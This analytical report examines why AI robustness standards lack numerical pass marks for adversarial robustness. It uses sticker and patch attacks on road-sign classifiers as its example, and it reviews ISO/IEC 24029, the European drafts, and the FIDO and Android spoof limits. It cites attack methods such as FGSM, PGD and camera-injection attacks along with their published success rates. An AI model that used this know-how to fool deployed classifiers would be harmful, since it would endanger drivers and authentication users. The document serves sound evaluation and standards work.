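# The missing acceptance thresholds for adversarial robustness in AI standards

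## What a robustness threshold consists of

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody manipulates its inputs to make it fail. An input altered or selected to cause an error is called an adversarial example. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can cause errors. The bodies that write technical standards now ask organisations to test for adversarial robustness. Such a test produces a number, and an acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding whether that number passes. The threshold is the numerical value in the rule.

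Road signs make a convenient example because an attacker needs no access to the car. A driver-assistance system photographs signs through the windscreen, a classifier assigns each image to a class such as "Stop" or "Speed Limit 45", and anyone can put stickers on a sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti, put them on a real Stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier labelled the sign as Speed Limit 45 in all of these images, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving past at up to 20 mph. They had built the classifier themselves (91% accuracy on ordinary test images) and cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the result does not carry over directly to cars on sale. Carlini, Athalye and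 colleagues (2019) also remark in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Road signs are still a useful example because researchers have used them to measure most of the quantities that a threshold involves.

### Budgets, rates and guarantees

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could paint over the whole sign. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers the system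 returns, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, so it belongs on the white-box side.

The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make in a test, often written ε under a stated distance measure. Under ℓ∞, a common measure for images, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs, the usual figure is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Such a limit does not suit stickers, which can change a few pixels by any amount. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the budget as an area, allowing one square patch that covers 2.4% of the image, in any position and with any content.

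Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defended classifiers, uses the strict form, in which an input counts only if the model gets it right for every permitted change. With n test images xᵢ, their correct labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a set Δ of permitted changes δ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

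The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum selects the worst change the attacker can make to that image, so the image counts as a failure if even one sticker among millions causes an error. Random trials are unlikely to find such rare errors. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

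Nobody can try every sticker, so testers run attack algorithms that search for a harmful one. The search can miss a harmful sticker that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues, there may be a stronger attack that nobody has discovered.

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on the same quantity. It is a mathematical guarantee, sometimes probabilistic, that no change within a stated budget alters the output for a given input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the methods, defines the probabilistic kind using a small error rate α. If a change within the budget does alter the output, the procedure must refuse the certificate with probability at least 1 − α, for instance 99.9%. Exact procedures are too slow for networks of ordinary size, and the faster ones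 often fail to certify inputs that are safe, so a refusal from a faster procedure does not prove that the input is vulnerable.

For road signs, the gap between the two bounds can be large. The defence that Saxena and colleagues use, PatchCleanser, blacks out parts of the image with 36 square masks, placed so that at least one fully covers any permitted patch. If the classifier names the sign correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, no permitted patch can change the defended output, and the image is certified. With an ordinarily trained network, only 4.8% of images were certified, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. Training on masked images raised the share to 60.0%. The same defended network correctly classified 93.7% of unaltered images and 85.7% of images carrying a patch from one attack. Its true robust accuracy on those 2,000 images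 is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that cause the targeted error, and a good deal depends on what counts as an attempt. Eykholt and colleagues count an image only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, so that they attribute to the sticker only what the sticker did. Counted that way, and for an attacker who is content with any wrong label, the two rates satisfy

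robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

where clean accuracy is the share of correct answers without an attack. Take 1,000 images and a clean accuracy of 90%. The classifier gets 900 right, an attack success rate of 20% turns 180 of those into errors, and 720 remain, which gives a robust accuracy of 72%. The 100 images that were wrong from the start count as failures too, since leaving the sign alone is one of the attacker's options. Anybody who reads "20% attack success" as "80% robust" is eight points too high.

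*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead counts every image as an attempt and any changed prediction as a success, even a change from one wrong label to another. If the attack in the example also changed the wrong label to a different wrong label on 60 of the 100 images that were already misclassified, the attack success rate would be 24%, while robust accuracy would still be 72%. Under this definition, attack success rate and robust accuracy are guaranteed to add up to 100% only when clean accuracy is 100%.

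### The six parts of an acceptance criterion

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that an assessment of robustness has to state which performance should stay stable and against which changes. A pass-or-fail criterion has to specify six things if two laboratories are to reach the same verdict on the same classifier. The values in this example are illustrative.

| Part | Example for the road-sign classifier |
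|---|---|
| Attacker | Wants any wrong reading; knows the model and its defence; can reach the sign but not the car |
| Permitted changes | One square sticker of up to 2.4% of the image area, any position, any pattern |
| Metric | Robust accuracy per image, on a stated set of Stop and speed-limit signs |
| Value | At least 95% |
| Statistical confidence | The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must reach the value |
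| Test effort | An adaptive attack with 10,000 model queries per image |

The phrase "95% robust accuracy" specifies the value and about half of the metric. Any one of the missing details could change a pass to a fail.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the same stickers on the same classifier, varying the cropping, and counted 60% success when the Stop sign had to be read as one particular speed limit and 100% when any wrong reading counted. The attacker's goal alone can therefore decide whether a classifier meets a threshold. The attacker's knowledge matters too. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) prepared stickers on publicly available models and tried them on four commercial car models whose software they could not inspect. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%,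 compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed the attacks. A classifier might well reach 95% against stickers prepared on another model and fail badly against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes more generally that success rates cannot be compared across threat models.

A criterion that does not specify the permitted changes has a trivial solution. At a budget of zero, robust accuracy is plain accuracy, so the second classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked would pass with its plain accuracy of 95.7%. Yet stickers made it read a Stop sign as Speed Limit 80 in 80% of the positions they tried. At the other extreme, a sticker as large as the sign defeats any classifier. Between these extremes, the budget can determine which of two models looks better. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues,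 2026) plots robust accuracy against budget for published defences. Moving the budget, ε, away from its customary value shifted 17 of the defences on CIFAR-10 by at least five places in the ranking under one distance measure.

A threshold has to define its metric precisely, because accuracy on single images does not determine how often an attack succeeds during a drive. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a Stop sign from such a system, stickers have to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to fool the camera only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and the classifier withstands the attack at each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others (a crude assumption, since neighbouring frames look alike). The fake sign then gets into memory on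 40% of drives, while the stickers almost never hide the Stop sign for the whole approach. The choice between attacked and certified accuracy can matter just as much. Under a minimum of 80%, the network of Saxena and colleagues passes on attacked accuracy and fails on certified accuracy.

A threshold rule also has to account for sampling error. If a system withstands the attack on 95 of 100 test images, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%; with 1,900 of 2,000, it runs from about 94% to 96%. A rule that only compares the observed rate with a 95% threshold passes both. The rule in the table would allow at most 83 failures in 2,000 images, rather than 100. Sampling error is the biggest problem in tests with real cars, because every drive takes time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025)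 reports road tests in which cars with commercial sign recognition passed the altered signs ten times per scenario, and the attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall. Ten drives are enough to show that an attack works but far too few to show that a system resists it, because a system that reads the sign correctly on all ten could still, at 95% confidence, misread it on up to 26% of drives.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a tester who searches less will tend to report a higher figure, and a confidence interval does not correct for this. The patch attack of Saxena and colleagues took 100 optimisation steps at one random position and targeted the network without its defence, a limitation they acknowledge. An adaptive attack would probably have lowered the 85.7%. Testers can measure search effort, as Scionis and colleagues do by counting queries, meaning forward and backward passes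 through the model. Under one distance measure, their set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack, the usual benchmark suite, on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. If the metric is certified accuracy, the test needs no attack, and the last row of the table would name the verification procedure and its error rate α.

### Standards, conformity assessment and assurance cases

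The six parts can be in different documents. A test method specifies how to obtain the number (which inputs, which attack, which calculation) so that different laboratories get comparable results, and it doesn't need a pass mark. A requirements standard contains provisions, marked by the verb "shall", that an organisation must meet before it can claim to follow the standard. A guidance document recommends and explains; NIST describes its own taxonomy as "voluntary guidance". A document's title does not reliably show which kind it is. The draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 of 8 December 2025, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, is titled as a methodology for statistical methods, but it contains many "shall" clauses, including one that requires the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment.

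Conformity assessment establishes whether a product or system meets specified requirements, and is carried out by the manufacturer or an outside body, depending on the scheme. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires one before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, as Tamponi and colleagues describe, and places the duty on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the law the standard covers. An assessor can check only what the requirement contains. If it sets a number, the assessor compares the test result with it, but if it tells the provider to choose the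 number, the assessor can check that the provider chose one and gave reasons.

Those reasons may take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. For the road-sign classifier, the top claim might be that a stickered speed-limit sign will not lead the car to drive dangerously fast on public roads. It would rest on narrower claims that the classifier meets its acceptance criterion, that map data catches most of the remaining misreadings, and that the driver can override the system in time. Test reports support the first of these narrower claims, but the other two need different evidence. The argument also has to account for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these protective measures, including the risk from the 5% of images that a 95% threshold allows the classifier to misread.

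## What the robustness and security standards require instead of a number

A standard can omit a robustness threshold, require the organisation to set one without giving a value, or give a procedure for deriving a value from facts about the system. If the standard omits the threshold, a provider who reports 40% robust accuracy and one who reports 90% both meet it. If it requires the organisation to set a threshold, both providers must commit to a figure and defend it, but one may choose 35% and the other 85%. Only a procedure would likely lead two providers of the same road-sign classifier to similar figures.

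### A compulsory threshold in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The fullest treatment is in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft dated 8 December 2025. It is the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) and covers statistical methods, which test a network on samples of data and prove nothing about inputs outside the sample. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the 24029 series as published in July 2026 but did not name its parts, so part 3 may have a later version with different wording. The draft's clause numbers do not match its own cross-references, so the clause titles are a safer guide.

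The draft covers a system's life cycle from inception to retirement. At inception, the organisation must record its robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them. It must also define thresholds and document their justification. During verification and validation, it tests the network in each part of the intended domain against the threshold for that part. It looks at each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and then at meaningful combinations. For road signs, that could mean one threshold for images taken at night, another for rain, and a further test for rain at night. If a move to different hardware changes the network's numerical precision, the organisation should check that the network still meets its thresholds. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and test the network on them against the same thresholds, at intervals that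 depend on the risk.

These requirements do constrain a provider. An organisation that accepted its classifier at 95% can't quietly accept 90% two years later and still claim to follow the standard.

The draft requires the organisation to define thresholds, but only recommends, with the verb "should", that it formally describe the type, variability and intensity of the disturbances. Another clause requires the organisation to define criteria for the atypical circumstances that it tests. Those criteria could include the area of a sticker, but the clause does not require this. An organisation could therefore document a threshold of 95% without clearly stating a perturbation budget, and the 95% would then mean very little.

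### The pass rules and how to choose their values

The draft describes five families of statistical methods, and each has a clause titled "Thresholding process". Three of these clauses contain a pass rule.

To assess performance drops, the organisation runs the same performance test under expected and unexpected conditions, and the system counts as robust if the difference is below the threshold. The draft lists adversarial testing as one example of this method. But a limit on the drop does not account for the system's starting performance. The network that Saxena and colleagues trained on masked images fell from 93.7% to 85.7% under attack, a drop of 8 percentage points. It would fail a 6-point limit, while a much worse classifier that fell from 60% to 55% would pass. The rule also fits attacks awkwardly, because it compares performance inside the intended domain with performance outside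 it, yet the draft elsewhere treats adversarial robustness as a property inside the domain.

Targeted assessment suits attacks better. The organisation models a disturbance explicitly, applies it to the test inputs and counts the failures. In one of the draft's examples, the tester randomly swaps neighbouring characters in a text and checks whether the output changes. The system counts as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. This rule has no confidence level, so it does not account for sampling error.

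The remaining pass rule comes from statistical reliability engineering, where engineers estimate the probability of rare failures. The organisation sets a critical probability in advance, and the system counts as robust if its estimated probability of violating the property is lower. Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by using a simulation that generates failures more often, or by splitting the problem into stages progressively closer to failure. This works for noise and wear, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose that one permitted change in a billion causes an error. The network would pass if the critical probability were one in a million, but an attacker who searches for the harmful change might still find it.

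The same group of clauses includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. One is Shannon entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with different internal units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The draft treats low values as a sign of robustness, but they are doubtful evidence of robustness to attacks because a classifier can be confident in a wrong answer.

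For all three pass rules, a threshold "shall be determined ahead of the assessment", and the draft lists the same things to consider: the task, the domain, the specific use case and context, the existing body of knowledge and applicable good practice. These are sensible considerations, but the draft contains no step that turns them into a number. Two manufacturers whose systems are both intended to read speed-limit and Stop signs in daylight could therefore set very different thresholds. One might note that a published defence certifies 60% of its test images, take this as good practice and set a threshold of 60%. The other might set 99% because a missed Stop sign can kill somebody. Both would have considered items on the list and could write a justification.

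Despite the clauses' title, the "process" is mainly a rule for applying a threshold that somebody has already chosen, so the draft belongs with the documents that require a threshold without giving a value. The threshold clauses use the passive voice ("shall be determined") and don't specify who chooses the threshold. The natural reading is that "the organization" conducting the assessment chooses it, since the draft assigns duties to that organization elsewhere.

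The draft comes closest to a procedure for setting thresholds in an exception to its rule. If an organisation sets no threshold at inception, it must define one during design and development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. For example, a developer could train a first road-sign classifier, find that stickers cause errors on 30% of images, and set the permitted failure rate at 35%. The developer would still have set the threshold in advance, because the formal assessment comes later.

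There is a case for allowing this, since nobody may know at inception what a network can achieve, and a figure chosen then could be unattainable or trivially easy. But a threshold based on the baseline mostly describes what the system can already do, and somebody still has to argue that a 35% failure rate is acceptable on the road. The draft also doesn't define the baseline, which could be the first trained network, an earlier product or a human driver. These would give very different thresholds.

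### Methods that only compare models

The draft has no pass rule for separability metrics or curvature analysis. It recommends that organisations use these methods to compare models, not in isolation as an absolute assessment of robustness. Because the draft uses the verb "should", an organisation could use either method as a pass mark without breaking a requirement.

The advice on separability is interesting because the draft links this method specifically to adversarial robustness. The method estimates how far an input must move before the network changes its decision. Let m be the lead of the winning class over the runner-up for a particular image, and let L be the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the image changes, under a chosen distance measure. No change smaller than

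m / L

can alter the decision, provided that L holds for every change of that size. With a lead of 0.6 and a rate of 20, the safe distance is 0.03, which is close to the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. L is known as a local Lipschitz constant. The method that the draft cites, SMART by Yuanchun Xiong and Baowen Zhang, estimates L with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from observed values to the largest one likely to exist.

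The result is a perturbation size, which an organisation would want to compare with its budget. The draft doesn't explain why it restricts the result to comparisons between models. A likely reason is that an estimate of L can be too low, which makes the calculated safe distance too large. A ranking may still be correct if such errors affect all the models similarly, but an acceptance threshold would let an unsafe model pass.

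Curvature analysis assumes that realistic data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input, which is called the manifold assumption. If the network's outputs form a simple, gently curved surface, small input changes should have less effect. An organisation can measure the curvature of two networks and prefer the flatter one, but there is no obvious way to convert a curvature value into how many signs a network will misread.

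### Two sentences on adversarial robustness

The last clause before the bibliography, "Measuring adversarial robustness", is two sentences long. According to the first, an organisation can measure adversarial robustness by computing the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum input perturbation. The second lists methods for producing the perturbation, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes the input once in the direction that most increases the network's error, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the maximum whenever a step exceeds it. The list also contains "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", which is odd because mechanistic interpretability normally means studying how a network's internal parts produce its output, and is not a standard way to generate attacks.

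Of the six parts of an acceptance criterion, the clause covers the metric and assumes a limit on permitted changes. Read literally, the metric counts every sample that the network misclassifies under attack, including those it got wrong before the attack, so it equals 100% minus robust accuracy. The clause does not set the size of the limit or the distance measure. It also sets no pass mark or confidence level, does not specify the attacker's goal or knowledge of the system, and does not require an adaptive attack.

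The choice of attack also matters more than the list suggests. A single gradient step usually finds fewer errors than a well-tuned iterative search with the same budget, so two laboratories could both follow the clause and report quite different misclassification rates for the same classifier.

An organisation can fill these gaps by combining clauses. It could include stickers in its description of disturbances, use an adaptive version of Projected Gradient Descent, count failures under the targeted assessment and set a limit in advance. Nothing in the draft prevents this, and the general duty to identify and evaluate risks to robustness makes plausible attacks hard to ignore. But the organisation makes nearly every decision that determines the verdict.

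### The two earlier parts of the series

Part 2 of the series, a full international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, which are its version of certified robustness. The developer describes the network and a requirement in the same mathematical language, then uses a solver or similar tool to check whether the network meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

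The central requirement concerns the stability criterion, which establishes whether the output stays the same throughout a given domain. The criterion must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability property that the developer expects. The developer can phrase the property as a closed question, asking whether the variation stays under a threshold, or as an open one, asking how large the stable domain is. An open question yields a size instead of a pass or fail result, so the standard allows an assessment without any threshold.

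If the acceptance criterion is a closed question, such as whether any permitted change alters the label of a particular Stop sign, the proof either succeeds or fails, and there is no tolerable failure rate to set for that image. The developer still has to choose the budget, which defines the permitted changes. According to the standard, the guarantee is also local and does not extend to other images in the test set. A developer with 2,000 images therefore also needs a rule for how many of them must have a proof.

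The numbers in the standard are illustrations, not limits that a product has to meet. In one example, the developer rotates an image of a car by up to 5 degrees and checks whether the network still recognises the car. Another example describes a domain of face images in which faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels. The standard is firmer about comparisons between models, which require the same task, domain and objective. A provider that proved stability over a smaller range of changes than a competitor therefore cannot properly claim that its network is more stable.

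The standard also defines sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies as the input changes. A limit on sensitivity could come from outside machine learning, as in an example from the robustness guide by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. In the example, the dose from an AI-controlled insulin pump must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. The developer can therefore use a medical limit for the output, but still has to choose the range of inputs over which it must hold.

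Part 1, an overview published as a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), describes the available techniques in more detail. Technical reports are informative documents, so an organisation can choose a low threshold, or none, without failing to comply.

### The European robustness draft has moved

Anyone looking for the European requirement on robustness could easily open the wrong draft. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the AI Act. It had planned to cover robustness in prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, lists the draft's subject as accuracy and robustness and shows that the comment period closed on 6 January 2026. In December 2025, AESIA still described this part as the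 future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness.

The division of the series into parts then changed. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a part 3 on transparency and human oversight, registered in March 2026. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3, with no part on robustness. Two new projects began on 4 August. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entries in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, list them as part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness.

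DIN's entry for part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. The entry dates a draft to January 2027. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standardisation experts, has the same abstract under the title "Transparency".

Robustness has therefore moved to the planned prEN 18229-5. DIN lists neither a scope nor a draft for it, so providers have no current draft to work from, although the committee may reuse the text it circulated in 2025. Tamponi and colleagues had already argued that the AI Act gives providers little concrete guidance on demonstrating robustness, and the reorganisation prolongs that lack of guidance.

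AESIA's non-binding guide is a partial substitute in the meantime. It advises providers to document their robustness metrics and thresholds, and how to obtain and interpret them. In one worked example, the tester of a system that detects false reports selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, then generates variants of each by randomly changing 5% of the words. This specifies the size of the change for one illustrative system, but random word changes are a weaker test than changes an attacker chooses. To serve as an acceptance criterion for adversarial robustness, the example would need a search for word changes that make the system fail, and a limit on failures.

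### "Objective criteria" in the cybersecurity draft

A separate draft, prEN 18282, also covers attacks on AI systems. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a cybersecurity specification for high-risk systems under Article 15(5) of the AI Act. According to the standards catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the committee submitted the draft to enquiry, the public comment stage, on 7 May 2026, and it is not harmonised. It therefore does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

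According to its scope, the draft prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal, which is unusual among these documents. If the criteria included values for robustness, prEN 18282 would be an exception to the general pattern. This seems possible because the contents list includes clauses on risk acceptance, attacker knowledge assumptions and acceptance criteria.

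The wording of those clauses is not freely available. The public preview ends partway through the definitions, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) entry lists the draft for sale from €149.80. Any classification of prEN 18282 based on the preview is therefore provisional.

Several signs in the preview suggest that the provider will have to supply the values. "Acceptance criteria" shares page 39 with four other headings, so it can hardly contain separate limits for every kind of high-risk system. The draft has no normative references, so it does not make the contents of any other standard binding. Its only normative annex on technical matters lists assets that need protection. The three pages on adversarial attacks and model evasion could still contain a value, but the contents list divides them into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, and none of the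 headings mentions a limit.

According to the draft's introduction, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft aims for an "appropriate" level of resilience and offers no guarantee against all attacks. Its definition of an adversarial example refers to a "small" perturbation that causes "significantly different" behaviour, but quantifies neither. A provider might argue that a large, visible sticker is therefore not an adversarial example, though the separate definition of model evasion has no size condition and would probably cover it.

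A related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable levels, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* entry. The scope of prEN 18282 goes further, since the document itself is supposed to provide the criteria. But objective criteria need not be numerical. For example, an assessor can check whether the provider has tested the system with an attacker who knows the model, but this criterion does not limit how often the attack may succeed.

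National bodies can use the enquiry to ask for further requirements. DIN accepted public comments until 15 July 2026, and the committee may change these clauses before the final version.

### Guidance documents and other standards

Some other documents set no thresholds because of their purpose. NIST's voluntary taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, defines terms for attacks and defences. ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems, and the British edition for public comment, BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025), has "guidance" in its title. ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026. Organisations can use the NIST and ISO/IEC documents to decide which attacks to test, but neither requires a particular result.

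The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a technical report on security testing, TR 104 066, in July 2024. It covers metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should, and differential testing, in which the tester compares several systems on the same input. It also covers adversarial attacks, including gradient-based attacks by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The report is more specific about the attacker than the two-sentence clause in 24029-3, but as a technical report it can describe tests but cannot require a particular result.

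The titles and catalogue descriptions of some published documents do not rule out a numerical threshold in the text. The European standard EN 304 223, whose September 2025 draft is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), sets "baseline" cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Because the baseline covers models of every kind, it is unlikely to include a robust-accuracy figure. DIN SPEC 92001-2, which a temporary consortium wrote under a fast-track procedure, deals directly with robustness. The abstract of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes quality requirements for every phase of an AI module's life but mentions no numerical limit.

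IEEE 3129-2023, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers testing and evaluating the robustness of image-recognition services, so it comes closest to the road-sign example. A test standard like this could specify which attacks to use and how to calculate the score, which would make results more comparable, but still leave the pass mark to whoever commissions the test. Some schemes do set pass marks, so leaving them out of a standard is a choice.

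In the table, "no binding value" means that the type of document rules out a compulsory threshold.

| Document | Status | What must be set | By whom | Value given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft, 8 December 2025 | Robustness objectives, metrics and thresholds, with reasons | The organisation conducting the assessment | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard, August 2023 | Range of inputs, range of outputs and expected stability property | The AI developer | None in the stability clauses |
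| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Nothing | Nobody | No binding value |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project begun 4 August 2026; no draft listed | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, May 2026 | Acceptance criteria, judging by a clause title | Probably the provider | Unconfirmed; clause not in the free preview |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published standard, version 2.1.1 | Baseline security measures | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; unlikely from its title |
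| ETSI TR 104 066 | Technical report, July 2024 | Nothing | Nobody | No binding value |
| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Published specification, December 2020 | Quality requirements for the AI module | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; none in the abstract |
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Published standard, 2023 | Unconfirmed; the subject is robustness testing of image recognition | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft, April 2025; still cited as a draft in May 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No binding value |
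| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | No binding value |

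## Standards and schemes that do set a pass mark

Some schemes do set numerical limits for attacks on machine learning. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login technology, limits how often a certified fingerprint or face reader may accept a fake, and Google does the same for Android phones. In China, a national standard sets the minimum share of a generative AI service's answers that must be free of prohibited content. None of these schemes sets a minimum for robust accuracy within a perturbation budget, so the narrower claim that no scheme sets that threshold is still true. The biometric limits come closest, because the testers make physical objects to fool a sensor, much as an attacker might make stickers to fool a road-sign classifier.

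### A test standard for fakes that has no limit

Showing a biometric sensor a fake, such as a gelatine fingertip or a printed photograph, is a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a system detects these attacks. Its metric for a complete system, which the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) also use, is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR):

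IAPAR = attacks accepted / attacks presented

This is an attack success rate. Testers calculate it separately for each "species" of fake, meaning all the fakes made by the same method from different people's fingers or faces.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. The Czech product-standards site nlfnorm.cz has what appears to be its conformance clause, which covers how testers plan, carry out and report an evaluation. An evaluation could therefore conform even if the face recognition system accepted every mask.

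A vendor who advertises a "pass" under this standard must therefore have taken the pass mark from another source, such as the test laboratory. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the laboratory allowed up to 1% of attacks to succeed in its Level 2 test. For a complete system, the test involved six people, five types of fake with up to $300 of materials per type, and 300 presentations, so a system could pass with at most three successful attacks.

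### FIDO's limits

FIDO certifies biometric readers for login devices. Since 2024 its requirements have also covered software that checks a selfie against the photograph in an identity document. Version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, sets an IAPAR limit of 15% for the two lower levels of reader and 7% for the two higher levels. The selfie software must have an IAPAR of at most 7% for each type of fake and below 4% across all types combined.

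A laboratory accredited by FIDO enrols 15 people and selects 14 types of fake, six from Level A and eight from Level B, whose fakes take more effort to make. It makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all, and presents each one ten times. That gives 150 attacks per type, of which the reader may accept at most 10 under the 7% limit or 22 under the 15% limit. The laboratory must also check that each fake, or each batch, is good enough to be a real test, for example by trying it on a similar system without fake detection.

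Judged by the six parts, this acceptance criterion is nearly complete, and it shows how precise such a criterion needs to be. The requirement for selfie software is "less than 4%", but an explanatory note allows 84 acceptances out of 2,100, which is exactly 4%. A product with 84 acceptances would pass under the note but fail under the requirement.

FIDO doesn't account for statistical uncertainty when it tests fakes. For ordinary false accepts, where an impostor uses their own finger or face, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit, but for fakes the laboratory only compares the observed rate with the limit. Under the 80% rule, a reader could accept only about 7 of 150 independent attacks and pass, instead of 10. The FIDO Alliance argues that vendors will aim well below the limit because they don't want to fail by chance. That is probably true of careful vendors,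 but a reader whose true acceptance rate for one type of fake is 9% would still pass on that type in about one test out of five.

FIDO also limits how often a reader may reject its owner, to 5% or 7% depending on the level. Without this limit, a reader that rejected everybody would get a perfect score against fakes. Robust accuracy doesn't need a second limit, because a road-sign classifier that never gives an answer scores zero.

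The limit has changed several times. A January 2018 draft required the IAPAR to be below 50% for every type of fake and below 20% for most of them. FIDO's Biometrics Working Group, which writes the requirements, changed this to 7% in August 2020, then added the separate 15% level in September 2021. At the same time, it cut the number of test subjects from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B types from six to eight. The requirements contain no calculation deriving either figure from a tolerable amount of fraud.

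These limits cover only what an attacker shows to the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a stolen or synthetic video straight into the software. This gives the attacker control of every pixel, as is usual in research on adversarial examples. FIDO sets no pass mark for injection attacks. The vendor documents its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation.

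### Android's three classes

Google can set limits for biometric unlocking because manufacturers must meet its Compatibility Definition Document before a device counts as Android-compatible. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* lists the limits on the spoof acceptance rate, Google's term for how often fakes and recordings fool a biometric reader. A phone may rely more on a reader that is fooled less often.

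| Class | All fakes | Level A | Level B | Any single type | What the phone may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (formerly Strong) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% | Go up to 72 hours without a PIN, pattern or password; let apps rely on the reader |
| 2 (formerly Weak) | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Go up to 24 hours; let apps use the reader, but not to release their protected keys |
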